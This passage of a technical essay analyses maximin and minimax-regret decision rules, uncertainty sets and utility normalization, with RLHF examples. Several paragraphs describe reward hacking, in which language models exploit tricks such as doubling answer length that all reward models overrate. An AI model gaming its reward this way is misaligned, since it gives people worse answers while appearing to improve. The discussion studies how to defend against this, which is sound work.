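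Claude Berge proved a general version of this in 1959. Under conditions that hold here, the best achievable value changes continuously as the problem changes, but the set of best options can suddenly shrink. For example, moving w by 0.04 changes a plan's score by 0.04 times the difference between a and b, a change of at most 0.4. No plan's lowest score can change by more than that, so neither can the best achievable value, V*. This bound doesn't limit how far the new best plan can be from the old one.

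The equal plan still guarantees 3.33 after the change, only 2 per cent less than the new plan. An agent that exactly maximizes V gives up all schooling for that difference. If the trustees were wrong to exclude w = 0.30, the new plan is worth 3.00 and the equal plan 3.33.

The upper limit of 0.9 doesn't affect either choice. With L at 0.30, changing the upper limit to 0.5 or 1 alters how steeply V falls beyond the turn, but the turn stays at a = b, where all the functions have the same value. With L at 0.34, the function with w = 0.9 isn't binding. The upper limit would matter only if it fell below 1/3. If the weights ran from 0.30 to 0.32, for example, buying only schooling would maximise every function in the set, so the charity would do that.

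The jump also depends on the budget line being straight. If each extra unit of a good cost more than the last, the line would bow outwards and each weight would have a single best plan that shifted gradually with the weight, so raising L from 0.30 to 0.34 would move the charity's plan smoothly. Sets of lotteries over finitely many outcomes also have flat sides, so an agent's choice among them can jump.

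## Does the least-supported part of the set decide the choice?

The charity's plan changed completely when the lower limit on w rose from 0.30 to 0.34, and the trustees could easily have set either limit on thin evidence. This suggests a general complaint about maximin, that the least-supported values seem to decide what the agent does. The values at the edge of a set are usually the furthest from the best guess, so they tend to have the least evidence behind them, and one of them always gives an option its lowest score.

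The complaint is only partly right. Poorly supported members often determine an option's score, but they do so by lowering it, and the agent then chooses something else. To test this, we need a value set whose width in each direction reflects how much data there is.

### The score for an ellipsoid

Suppose each option has n features, such as the hours of tutoring and the number of meals it provides. Its utility is a weighted sum of them, w·f = w1f1 + ... + wnfn, where f lists the feature amounts and w the weights. An analyst estimates the weights from data as ŵ. The covariance matrix S describes the errors in ŵ. Each diagonal entry is the square of one weight's standard error, which is the typical size of the error in that weight. The other entries describe whether errors in different weights tend to move together.

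A common choice of value set contains all the weights that satisfy

(w − ŵ)′S⁻¹(w − ŵ) ≤ k².

This set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball centred on the estimate. It extends further in directions with less data, and k sets its overall size. Finding an option's lowest score takes four steps.

1. Every member can be written as w = ŵ + kS^½z, where S^½ is the matrix square root of S and z is a vector of length at most 1.
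2. The option's score under that member is ŵ·f + k(z·S^½f).
3. The second term is lowest when z has length 1 and points directly away from S^½f. It then equals −k times the length of S^½f.
4. That length is √(f′Sf), where f′Sf is the sum of fi·Sij·fj over all pairs of features. So V(f) = ŵ·f − k√(f′Sf).

The square root is the standard error of the option's estimated value, so the agent takes the estimate and deducts k standard errors.

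The third step also gives the worst-case weights, ŵ − kSf/√(f′Sf). If the errors are independent, the weight on feature i falls by k·si²·fi/√(f′Sf), where si is its standard error. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so a feature with a hundredth of the data has ten times the standard error. Because the standard error is squared, the worst case for an option with equal amounts of both features moves the poorly measured weight a hundred times as far as the other.

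This formula applies directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of a language model's answers and then train the language model to earn a high reward. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They constructed a problem with four options in which an agent that uses the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. With high probability, an agent that uses the robust score loses at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of comparisons.

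Later work uses the same kind of set. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the worst reward over an ellipsoid around the estimated weights. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), which deals with agents that learn from recorded data, uses an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions the data cover better.

### A wide edge repels the choice

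Suppose two features each have an estimated weight of 1, with a standard error of 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. The errors are independent, and k = 2. The table gives the lowest scores of four options. Its last column shows what happens if the analyst wrongly treats the second weight as known exactly.

| Option | Estimated value | Lowest score, standard errors 0.1 and 1 | Lowest score, standard errors 0.1 and 0 |
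|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of the first feature | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One unit of the second | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Three units of the second | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| One unit of each | 2 | −0.01 | 1.8 |

With the correct standard errors, the agent picks one unit of the first feature. One unit of the second scores 1 − 2 = −1, and each further unit lowers the score by another 1. The worst case for these options is a weight of −1 on the second feature, which little evidence supports. That member of the set determines the score of every option that relies on the second feature alone, so the agent avoids them all. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes the simplest version of this effect, in which each option has its own separate reward. The method deducts a multiple of 1/√n from an option that people have compared n times, so options with few comparisons are less likely to be chosen.

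The agent still uses a little of the second feature. If it has one unit of the first and can add any amount of the second, it does best by adding about 0.058 units, which raises the score from 0.80 to 0.83. Independent errors partly cancel, so a small amount of a doubtful feature adds almost no risk. As the amount grows, the worst-case weight on the second feature falls from 1, and the agent stops adding when that weight reaches zero.

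How strongly the agent avoids a doubtful feature also depends on the formula. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a score that subtracts σ²/(2β) from the estimated reward when the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. σ is the standard error of the reward, and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its original behaviour. With β = 1, b units of the second feature score b − b²/2. This score is highest at one unit, where it is 0.5, whereas the ellipsoid with k = 2 gives any amount a negative score. A smaller β brings the rule closer to pure worst-case choice.

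Avoiding uncertain options can mean losing a lot of value. The second weight could be 3 as easily as −1, in which case three units of the second feature would be worth 9. The ellipsoid limits the loss if the true weights lie inside it. The chosen option is worth at least its own lowest score, which is at least as high as the lowest score of the best option, f*. That score is at most 2k√(f*′Sf*) below what f* is really worth, so the agent can't lose more than this by missing f*. If f* is three units of the second feature, the limit is 12. Zhu and colleagues proved a bound of this kind, which is useful only if the data cover the best option well.

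Whether an option counts as well covered depends on the baseline the agent scores it against. Suppose two options each contain one unit of feature A, and only one of them also contains a unit of feature B. People's comparisons between the two reveal the weight on B but nothing about the weight on A. If the agent scores options from zero, both look extremely risky, and an option without A looks safer. Zhu and colleagues instead subtract the features of a reference option, and suggest using the features that appear most often in the data. The unknown value of A then cancels for the two familiar options, and an option without A becomes the risky one.

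### A falsely narrow edge attracts it

In the last column of the table, the analyst sets the second standard error to zero. The agent now takes three units of the second feature and expects a guaranteed value of 3. If the true weight is −1, the result is worth −3. With ten units on offer, the agent would take all ten and lose 10.

The two columns have the same estimates, the same rule and equally poor data. They differ only in whether the set is wide enough to reflect how poor the data are. If it is, the agent is less likely to choose options near the poorly supported edge, because the set includes bad scores for them. If the edge is too narrow, the agent is more likely to choose options in that direction, because they keep their full estimated value, including any errors. Maximin therefore protects the agent only against the uncertainty that its designer included in the set.

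A designer can make the set too narrow without explicitly setting any weight to zero. Leaving a feature out of the model fixes its weight at zero, so the agent will give up any amount of that feature for a small gain in another. A model can also be wrong about the form of the utility function. If people value the first ten meals but not the next thousand, more data about small numbers of meals will shrink the standard error without correcting the prediction for large numbers.

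Another way is to estimate uncertainty from disagreement. *Iterative Data Smoothing* points out that exact confidence intervals for neural networks can be hard and costly to calculate. A common substitute is to train several reward models and treat the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what this spread misses. Suppose J models, which they call judges, have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, and no judge is systematically more generous than the others. Then

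- the error of their average score has variance σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), and
- their expected disagreement, also measured as a variance, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five judges, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the two variances are 0.92 and 0.08. Typically, the average score is wrong by about 0.96, but the judges differ from their average by only about 0.28. An analyst who used this disagreement as the standard error would draw a set less than a third as wide as it should be.

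No analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores therefore don't show whether an answer is good or every judge overrates it by the same amount. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about the errors.

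A shared error does more harm when an agent searches through more candidates. If the agent picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the judges overrate the winner on average, and this limit grows with √(log K). For normally distributed errors and the five judges above, it is about 1.6 for four candidates and 2.9 for a hundred.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found shared errors of this kind in trained reward models. It examined five tricks that earned language models higher rewards without improving their answers. Combining several reward models prevented none of them, because all the reward models gave higher rewards to answers that used the tricks. In one case, the answers became twice as long. The paper attributes this failure to training, which can move a language model's outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly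 in the same way. Taking the lowest reward doesn't help there, because it is also too high.

Some training methods do the opposite and leave rewards unconstrained wherever a reference policy never visits, which puts the edge of the set there as far out as possible.

### The binding member may have good support

The binding member of the set is the one that gives an option its lowest score, whether the evidence for that member is strong or weak. Suppose the charity's limit of w ≥ 0.34 comes from a careful survey and the limit of w ≤ 0.9 is a guess. Since only w = 0.34 is binding, the surveyed limit decides the plan and the guess has no effect.

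A similar problem arises when engineers train one model for several groups of data and minimize its highest error across the groups. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) warns that a single very noisy group can dominate the maximum, so that training does little to reduce error on the others. The noisy group dominates because no model predicts it well, even if engineers have millions of examples from it and know exactly how noisy it is.

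Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with one noiseless group, one noisy group and two candidate models. Minimizing the highest error selects a model whose error on one group is 0.21 higher than that of the best model for that group. The other candidate's error is never more than 0.03 higher than the best on either group. They therefore propose comparing each group's error with the lowest error achievable on it. But they also give an example where minimizing the highest error arguably makes the better choice, so training shouldn't always discount a group that is hard to satisfy.

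### Boxes and ellipsoids

Two sets can agree about the uncertainty in every single weight and still give very different scores. Suppose there are 100 features, each with an estimated weight of 1 and a standard error of 0.1, and that k = 2. A box set lets each weight vary by two standard errors independently of the others, so every weight can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. The lowest score of an option is then

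V(f) = ŵ·f − k(s1|f1| + ... + sn|fn|).

An option with one unit of each feature has an estimated value of 100. The box deducts 100 × 0.2 = 20, for a score of 80. The ellipsoid with independent errors deducts 2 × √(100 × 0.01) = 2, for a score of 98. For an option with one unit of a single feature, both sets deduct 0.2.

The difference comes from the box's corners. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ corners, this option gets its lowest score at the one where all 100 weights are 0.8. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that every weight is that low or lower is about 1 in 10¹⁶⁴. The analyst may have good evidence that each weight could be 0.8, but has practically none that they all are. In this case, the complaint about unsupported members is justified. The box also steers the agent away from options that spread their value over many features, even though spreading normally reduces risk.

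But the corner is much less absurd if the errors have a common cause, such as one biased interviewer who measured all 100 weights. The off-diagonal entries of S let the ellipsoid account for correlated errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the deduction rises from 2 to 6.6. It rises to 14.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 20, the same as for the box, at a correlation of 1. Assuming independence is therefore another way to make the set too small, and even a small correlation matters when there are many features.

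The choice of k also matters. For one option fixed in advance, deducting two standard errors gives a true lower limit about 98 per cent of the time. But an agent chooses after seeing the estimates, so it tends to pick options whose estimates are too high. For the limits to hold for every option at once, the set should contain the true weights. With 100 independent errors, the true weights typically lie about ten standard errors from the estimate (√100 = 10), so an ellipsoid with k = 2 almost never contains them. A 95 per cent chance of containing them requires k of about 11, which raises the deduction for an option with one unit of each feature to about 11. A box with the same 95 per cent chance deducts about 35. The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues grows with the number of features because the k needed to contain the true weights grows too.

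### A budget of uncertainty

In the early 2000s, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a set between the best guess and the full box. The analyst chooses a number Γ, called the budget of uncertainty, and assumes that at most Γ of the weights are at their worst values while the rest equal their estimates. Several weights may also share the budget by moving part of the way to their worst values. The deduction for an option is the sum of its Γ largest individual deductions. When Γ is 0, the set contains only the estimates, and when Γ is 100 in the example, the set is the full box.

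With one unit of each of the 100 features, a budget of 10 deducts 10 × 0.2 = 2, as much as the ellipsoid with independent errors. A budget of 30 deducts 6. If the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than 0.2, an option fixed in advance falls below its score with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n), by Bertsimas and Sim's bound. For a budget of Γ = 30 and n = 100 features, this is about 1.1 per cent. The budget set has flat sides, so a linear program remains linear, whereas an ellipsoid requires a somewhat harder calculation.

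Bertsimas and Sim used the term "price of robustness" for the value that an agent gives up for protection. They measured it in a cargo problem with 200 items, each weighing up to 10 per cent more or less than expected. Full protection against overloading reduced the value of the cargo by 5.5 per cent. Protection against about 37 items being heavier than expected at once reduced it by only 1.54 per cent, and the chance of overloading was at most 0.57 per cent.

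The shape of the set can also change what an agent does. Suppose an investor can leave her money in the bank at 5 per cent or divide it among 199 assets with independent returns. The assets' expected returns range from just over 5 per cent to 35 per cent, but each could return nothing or lose money. With a box, the worst case is that every asset gives its lowest return at once, so she leaves everything in the bank. With a budget set, she invests in the assets and gets a return of at least about 10 per cent, if she accepts a 0.5 per cent risk of falling short. An ellipsoid cut off at the sides of the box raises this minimum to 12 per cent at the same risk.

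A budget set also has a falsely narrow edge. With Γ = 10 and equal standard errors, the agent deducts 2 from an option with one unit each of ten features, and the same amount from an option with one unit each of a hundred. Because features beyond the tenth don't increase the deduction, the agent favours options that rely on many uncertain features at once. This is reasonable when the errors are independent but risky when one mistake affects them all.

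Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, apply a similar budget to utility functions for money. They describe a utility curve by how much it rises between successive amounts, and a person's choices between lotteries limit how large each rise can be. Their best guess is a central member of the set of curves that remain. The worst case can then change only Γ of the rises from their central values, which gives a smaller set. The full set contains the person's true curve or a close approximation, but the smaller set may not, because the central values may be wrong.

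Their second scheme narrows the ranges by different proportions instead of reducing some of them to a single point. In one setting with nine rises, one range keeps its full width, the next keeps 54 per cent and the last keeps 14 per cent, and the worst case determines which rise gets which proportion. Zhang and colleagues say this reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of excluding the true curve. In their portfolio tests, the guaranteed value rose as either scheme narrowed the set, even though the investor had answered no more questions.

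## How do the scale and zero point of each utility function change the result?

A designer can raise the guaranteed value by narrowing the value set, without learning anything about what is right. Changing the zero point or unit of one utility function in the set can also change the guaranteed value, as well as which option is chosen. Preferences don't determine a function's zero point or unit, so the designer has to choose both, and those choices help determine which function gives an option its lowest score.

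### One division on several scales

Suppose an agent divides 12 units of a resource among three projects, giving them a, b and c units. Three people each care only about their own project, and their utility is proportional to what it gets. The designer writes their utility functions as a, b and c/100. To maximize the lowest score, the agent must make all three scores equal, because otherwise it could raise the lowest by moving some of the resource to that project. The first two projects therefore get about 0.12 units each, and the third gets about 11.76, or 98 per cent of the resource.

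If the designer writes the functions as a/12, b/12 and c/12 instead, the scores are equal when each project gets 4 units. The three people still rank every division, and every lottery over divisions, exactly as before, so any unanimous preference between two divisions is unchanged. The numbers matter only when the functions disagree and the rule compares scores to choose between divisions.

If the functions are r·a, s·b and t·c, maximin gives the projects shares in proportion to 1/r, 1/s and 1/t, so the project with the smallest multiplier gets the most. An agent that maximizes the sum of the functions instead favors the project with the largest multiplier. For example, an agent that maximizes a + b + c/100 gives the third project nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that weights several moral theories by its confidence in them. If one theory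 is measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second has numbers a million times larger and dominates the sum.

Moving a function's zero point doesn't change which option has the highest sum, because it adds the same amount to every option's total. It can change the maximin choice, though. With the functions a, b and c − 6, the agent gives the third project 8 units and the others 2 each. If the third function is c − 12 instead, the agent gives that project all 12 units.

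The zero point causes trouble in practice when developers combine reward models. The usual training method assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change how well a model fits the data. *Helping or Herding?* points out that the minimum across several models is meaningless if each model's rewards are shifted by a different constant. It adds a small training penalty on the square of the two rewards' sum, which pushes each pair towards an average of zero. Models trained on ratings of single answers, such as whether a summary is accurate, don't need this penalty because the ratings already fix the zero point.

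### Zero at the status quo

The low-impact AI design sets every function to zero at the status quo, so the system never picks a plan that scores lower than immediate shutdown on any function in the set. This protection doesn't depend on the functions' units, because changing the units can't turn a loss into a gain.

Using the status quo as the zero point requires a good forecast of what people would do without the system, including what other AI systems they would build. The system also needs the information its designers have, because a plan that looks harmless on the system's evidence can look harmful on theirs.

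Suppose each of the three projects already has 2 units and the agent can hand out the remaining 6. If the utility functions share the same scale, each project gains 2. If the third function is c/100, the third project gains 5.88 of the 6. Setting each function's zero at the status quo ensures that no project loses, but the scales still determine how the agent divides the gains.

Suppose the projects already have all 12 units between them. Any change takes something from at least one project, so the system can't improve on shutting down. The same happens if the set contains both a function v and its opposite, −v, since whatever raises one lowers the other. The system could then act only in ways that leave the expected value of v unchanged.

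By the minimax theorem, when the option set and the value set are convex and compact, the system can improve on the status quo under every function unless some mixture of those functions already ranks the status quo at least as high as every other option. An even mixture of v and −v is zero everywhere, so it ranks all options equally. An even mixture of a, b and c depends only on the total, which can't exceed 12. Adding functions to the set, even for safety, makes such a mixture more likely, and so makes it more likely that no option improves on the status quo under every function.

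One objection to the design is that a function with scores offset far below the others, such as c − 12 in the set a, b and c − 12, would leave little of the system's attention and resources for the rest. The designer replies that setting every function's zero at the status quo removes such offsets, but that some functions may still be much harder to raise above zero than others and would take more of the resources. A soft minimum, which also gives some weight to the higher scores, might reduce the problem.

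The reply doesn't specify what "harder to raise" means. The third project may need a hundred times as much of the resource to do the same amount of good, or the designer may have chosen a larger unit. Both cases give the function c/100, so the rule assigns the third project 98 per cent of the resource in both. Some people would accept that share in the first case in order to treat the third person equally, but nothing justifies it in the second.

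### Scoring options by regret

Another rule starts from the best option each function could have had. An option's regret under u is

R(x, u) = (the maximum of u(y) over all y in X) − u(x).

Under minimax regret, a rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent picks the option whose largest regret across the value set is smallest. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts an example from Savage's 1954 book in which a decision maker who considers only the worst-case payoff may ignore even extensive information. This can happen when one utility function scores every option far lower than the others do. That function then always supplies the minimum, so evidence about the others cannot affect the choice. Savage suggested regret as a replacement, but Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that it has the same flaw.

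Adding a constant to u changes both terms of the regret by the same amount, so the zero point no longer matters. Minimax regret is equivalent to maximin after shifting each listed function so that its best available option has utility zero.

For a fixed option x, the maximum regret over a compact convex set of utility functions also occurs at an extreme point. Regret is the best available score minus u(x). The best available score is convex in u, because the highest score under a mixture of two utility functions is at most the same mixture of their separate highest scores. Since u(x) is linear in u, regret is also convex in u, and the result follows from Bauer's maximum principle.

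The units still matter, but in the opposite direction. With the functions a, b and c/100, the best available scores are 12, 12 and 0.12. The third person's regret is at most 0.12, so the agent ignores it and splits the resource between the other two projects, leaving each of the first two people with a regret of 6. If the third function is 100c instead, giving that project nothing produces a regret of 1,200, so the agent gives it almost everything. The table shows the division (a, b, c) under each rule.

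| Functions | Maximin | Minimax regret | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c/100 | 0.12, 0.12, 11.76 | 6, 6, 0 | any split of 12 between a and b |
| a/12, b/12, c/12 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | any division |
| a, b, 100c | 5.97, 5.97, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.06, 11.88 | 0, 0, 12 |
| a, b, c − 6 | 2, 2, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | any division |

Under the regret rule, a fairly small change of unit can also leave a function with no effect on the result. The third project gets nothing once its function is scaled down to c/2 or smaller, whereas maximin would give it 6 units at c/2.

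The two rules agree in the second row because all three functions have the same best score, 1. Each function's regret is then 1 minus its score, so the function with the lowest score has the largest regret.

Because regret depends on the best available option, adding or removing an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose the agent can choose only among three whole plans, without lotteries. Plan P gives the projects 8, 4 and 0 units, plan Q gives 0, 8 and 4, and plan R gives 4, 0 and 8. The functions are a, b and c. If only P and Q are available, P's largest regret is 4 and Q's is 8, so the agent picks P. Similarly, it picks Q over R and R over P, so its choices form a cycle. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives a similar cycle, and an example with three fixed options where the rule picks one that no set of probabilities for the scenarios would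 rank first. Maximin has no such cycle, because V(x) doesn't depend on what else is available.

Low regret on one set of options also doesn't guarantee low regret on another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) therefore estimates each stakeholder's utility weights directly, so that the weights remain usable when the possible policies change.

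### Regret in decisions over time

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied the rule to an agent that acts repeatedly. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action earns a reward and affects the chances of reaching each next state. The agent follows a policy, which specifies what to do in each state. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to collect it, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is linear in the rewards, so if the possible rewards form a polytope, only its corners matter.

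If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward function in the set. This guarantee is useful but takes a lot of computation, because finding the largest regret means searching over rival policies as well as reward functions. The exact method is practical only for small problems, whereas maximin requires solving only two linear programs.

Regan and Boutilier used regret mainly to decide what to ask the user. Each question is whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its remaining range. Their program multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy, or the strongest competing policy, collects that reward, and picks the reward with the highest product. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68 per cent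 of the original uncertainty, measured as the total width of the ranges, remained, and most of it concerned rewards that could no longer change the decision.

The regret program even achieved a higher worst-case value than the maximin programs, except in the early stages. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions, which shrank the set where it mattered. For any given set, maximin still gives the best worst case by definition. In a larger problem, sharing computing resources between two servers, the regret program asked about 12 per cent of the 900 rewards and the maximin program asked about 68 per cent.

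The choice of unit causes less difficulty in these problems because all the candidate rewards describe one user on one scale. Each question can offer the user a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, which ties every reward to the same best and worst outcomes.

The same is true when every candidate is a small alteration of a single learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the two rules in that setting. Suppose a language model can give three answers with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these rewards add up to at most 2. By the paper's formulas, maximin gives the first two answers a probability of one half each, to limit the damage if either reward is too high, while minimax regret gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the learned reward ranks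 the answers correctly, minimax regret never does worse than maximin, however inaccurate the numbers are.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model by several methods and measured the improvement with a separate reward model. The best regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 0.79 for maximin and 1.27 for a standard method with no protection. A simpler regret method reached only 1.17, so regret alone doesn't explain the best result.

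### Range, variance and the status quo

When the functions come from different people or moral theories, their preferences don't supply a common scale, so the designer has to adopt a convention. The simplest is range normalization, which rescales each function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the example, it turns a, b and c/100 into a/12, b/12 and c/12, whatever units the designer started with. It assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally for every function.

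Range normalization uses only the highest and lowest values of each utility function. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object to this with the case of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99 per cent confidence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she maximizes expected value by telling the truth. Maximin gives the same answer even if her confidence in the second theory is far lower, because the lie scores 0 under that theory, while letting her family die barely changes the utilitarian score.

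MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every function the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread around their average, so that theories held with equal confidence have equal influence. A function that scores all options the same does not affect how a sum ranks the options, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest such constant function. With n options, a function's scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The straight-line distance from that point to the nearest constant function is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. But if distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same approach leads back to range normalization.

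To normalize by variance, the designer must also decide which options to count, and how often. Suppose the designer calculates variance from three plans that each give all 12 units to one project. The functions then have equal variances, and each project gets 4 units. If the designer lists the third plan twice, in two colours of ink, the third function's standard deviation rises from 5.66 to 6 and that of the others falls to 5.20. Dividing by these numbers and applying maximin gives the third project 4.39 units. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining moral theories, counts this sensitivity to copies as a serious weakness. Range normalization doesn't have this weakness. MacAskill and colleagues weight the options by the decision maker's initial probabilities, which can allow for copies, but this requires a way to choose the probabilities.

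The argument for equal variance was made for sums and applies poorly to maximin. Unlike a sum, maximin needs a common zero point, and the natural choice here is each function's average score. Suppose a function scores 99 per cent of options equally and the rest much lower. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its highest score is only about 0.1. No option can then have a guaranteed value above about 0.1, so once the scores on the other functions reach that level, the agent has no reason to raise them further.

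Range and variance normalization both ignore what each project already has. If the projects start with 8, 2 and 2 units, either method leads to 4 each, and the first project loses half. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) raises this objection to variance normalization as a basis for compromise, because one party may end up worse off than without a deal. Setting zero at the status quo rules that out, but it assumes that the starting point deserves protection, regardless of how the first project got its 8 units.

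A designer can also choose whether to normalize over today's options or over all the options that might ever arise. MacAskill and colleagues show that every method that normalizes separately for each decision can lead to cycles like the one with plans P, Q and R. Such methods also treat every decision as equally important to every function. But the wider set can include extremes that have little to do with the current choice. If a possible future plan would give the third project 1,200 units, range normalization over all possible options turns that project's function into c/1,200, while the others stay at a/12 and b/12. The third project then again gets 98 per cent in today's division. MacAskill and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over possible decisions according to their probability, but they admit that few people could do the calculation.

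Setting each function's zero at the status quo still leaves its unit to be chosen. One suggestion in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* is to give an extra dollar the same value under every function, so that remote extremes don't affect the scale. This works badly for a theory under which money matters little, and the proposer suggested using a broad basket of resources instead.

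Scaling utility functions by the full range of outcomes rather than by the value of the first dollar can reverse a decision. Liu and colleagues give every function a score of 0 at the lowest amount of money and 1 at the highest, and correctly note that this doesn't affect the preferences it represents. But suppose an investor may be risk-neutral, or may value each dollar equally up to $30 and get nothing from any more. The investor chooses between a sure $35 and an even chance of $20 or $60. On a scale from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100, the sure amount scores 0.35 and 1 under the two functions, and the gamble scores 0.40 and 0.83, so maximin picks the gamble because its lower score is higher. If the first dollar is instead worth 1 under both functions, the sure amount scores 35 and 30 and the gamble scores 40 and 25, so maximin picks the sure amount.

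The cautious pricing rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues doesn't require choosing a scale, because it compares sure amounts of money instead of utilities. It values the gamble at $25, the lowest sure amount that is as good as the gamble under either function, and so prefers the sure $35. The rule requires a good that has value under every function, and the three people dividing the 12 units have no such good.

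## How much of the decision can one extreme member take over?

In the last example, a large unit for one function gave one project 98 per cent of the resource. One member can also control the result when every score is on the same scale, and researchers in several fields have worked out exactly how much control it can have. Their sets contain statistical parameters or models of the economy instead of utility functions. The same mathematics applies because each model gives every option an expected loss, and the negative of that loss is a utility function over the options. The least favourable prior over the models corresponds to u*.

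### Guessing a number between two limits

A statistician takes one measurement X, which equals an unknown mean θ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. She knows θ lies between −m and m. She wants an estimator, a rule that turns X into a guess of θ, with the lowest worst-case expected squared error. Each value of θ corresponds to one utility function. But θ is a parameter, like the position of the landfill, so the worst values need not be at the ends of its range.

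For a narrow range, they are. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that if the interval is no more than about two standard deviations wide, the best worst-case estimator is the one that suits a prior on two points. The two points are the endpoints, with probability one half each. Dou and van Eeden (2009), in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean*, give the limit as m ≈ 1.0567 and the estimator as

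guess = m·tanh(mX),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If θ were either m or −m with equal chances, the odds in favour of m after a measurement X would be e^(2mX) to 1, and the average of the two values at those odds is m·tanh(mX).

When m = 1, this estimator has an expected squared error of 0.45 if θ is at either end and about 0.39 if θ is zero. Its error never exceeds 0.45, and no estimator can have a lower worst case because none can average less than 0.45 over the two ends. Without the limits on θ, the estimator with the smallest worst-case error is X itself, which has an expected squared error of 1. When m rises to 1.0567, the error at zero equals the error at the ends. Beyond that point, a prior on the ends alone is no longer least favourable.

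All the weight is on the ends of the range, but the estimator's guesses still fall between them. With m = 1, a measurement of 0.5 leads to a guess of 0.46. Dou and van Eeden compared this estimator with one that treats every value in the range as equally likely, and found that it does worse in the middle of the range and better near the ends.

The ends lose their hold as the range widens. For m between 1.4 and 1.6, Casella and Strawderman's least favourable prior also includes θ = 0, with about a third of the probability when m is 1.5. Barletta and Dytso (2026), in *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that no single value can have a probability above

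π^(3/2) / √(2(m² + π²)),

which is 38 per cent for m = 10 and 4 per cent for m = 100. They also showed that the number of values with positive probability grows faster than the range itself. For very wide ranges, the prior approaches a smooth curve proportional to cos²(πθ/2m), which is highest in the middle and zero at the ends. Under that curve, the middle half of the range has 82 per cent of the probability, and the outermost tenth has less than 0.2 per cent.

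When the range is wide, one measurement nearly always shows which end θ is at, so a prior on the ends alone would leave the statistician with almost no error. The difficult values are in the middle, where knowing the limits doesn't help her. So how much the extremes matter depends on how much the agent will learn before it chooses, compared with the width of the set. Narrowing a set can even increase the share of the weight at its ends.

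When part of the prior is fixed in the middle, the least favourable place for the rest is further out, because the fixed part already covers the middle. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) studies this for removing noise from signals, where many of the true values are zero. It fixes a share of the probability at zero and lets the rest take its least favourable form. The rest sits entirely on the endpoints for every m up to 2.28 when half the probability is fixed at zero, and up to 2.70 when nine tenths is fixed.

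### Demand with only two values

A newsagent buys a magazine for $1 a copy and sells it for $5, and unsold copies are worthless. She knows that demand averages 100 copies with a standard deviation of 20, but nothing else about it. Her set therefore contains every demand distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Herbert Scarf solved this problem in 1958, and Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate his solution. Let μ be the mean, σ the standard deviation and q the number of copies she orders. Unless q is small, the worst distribution has just two possible values:

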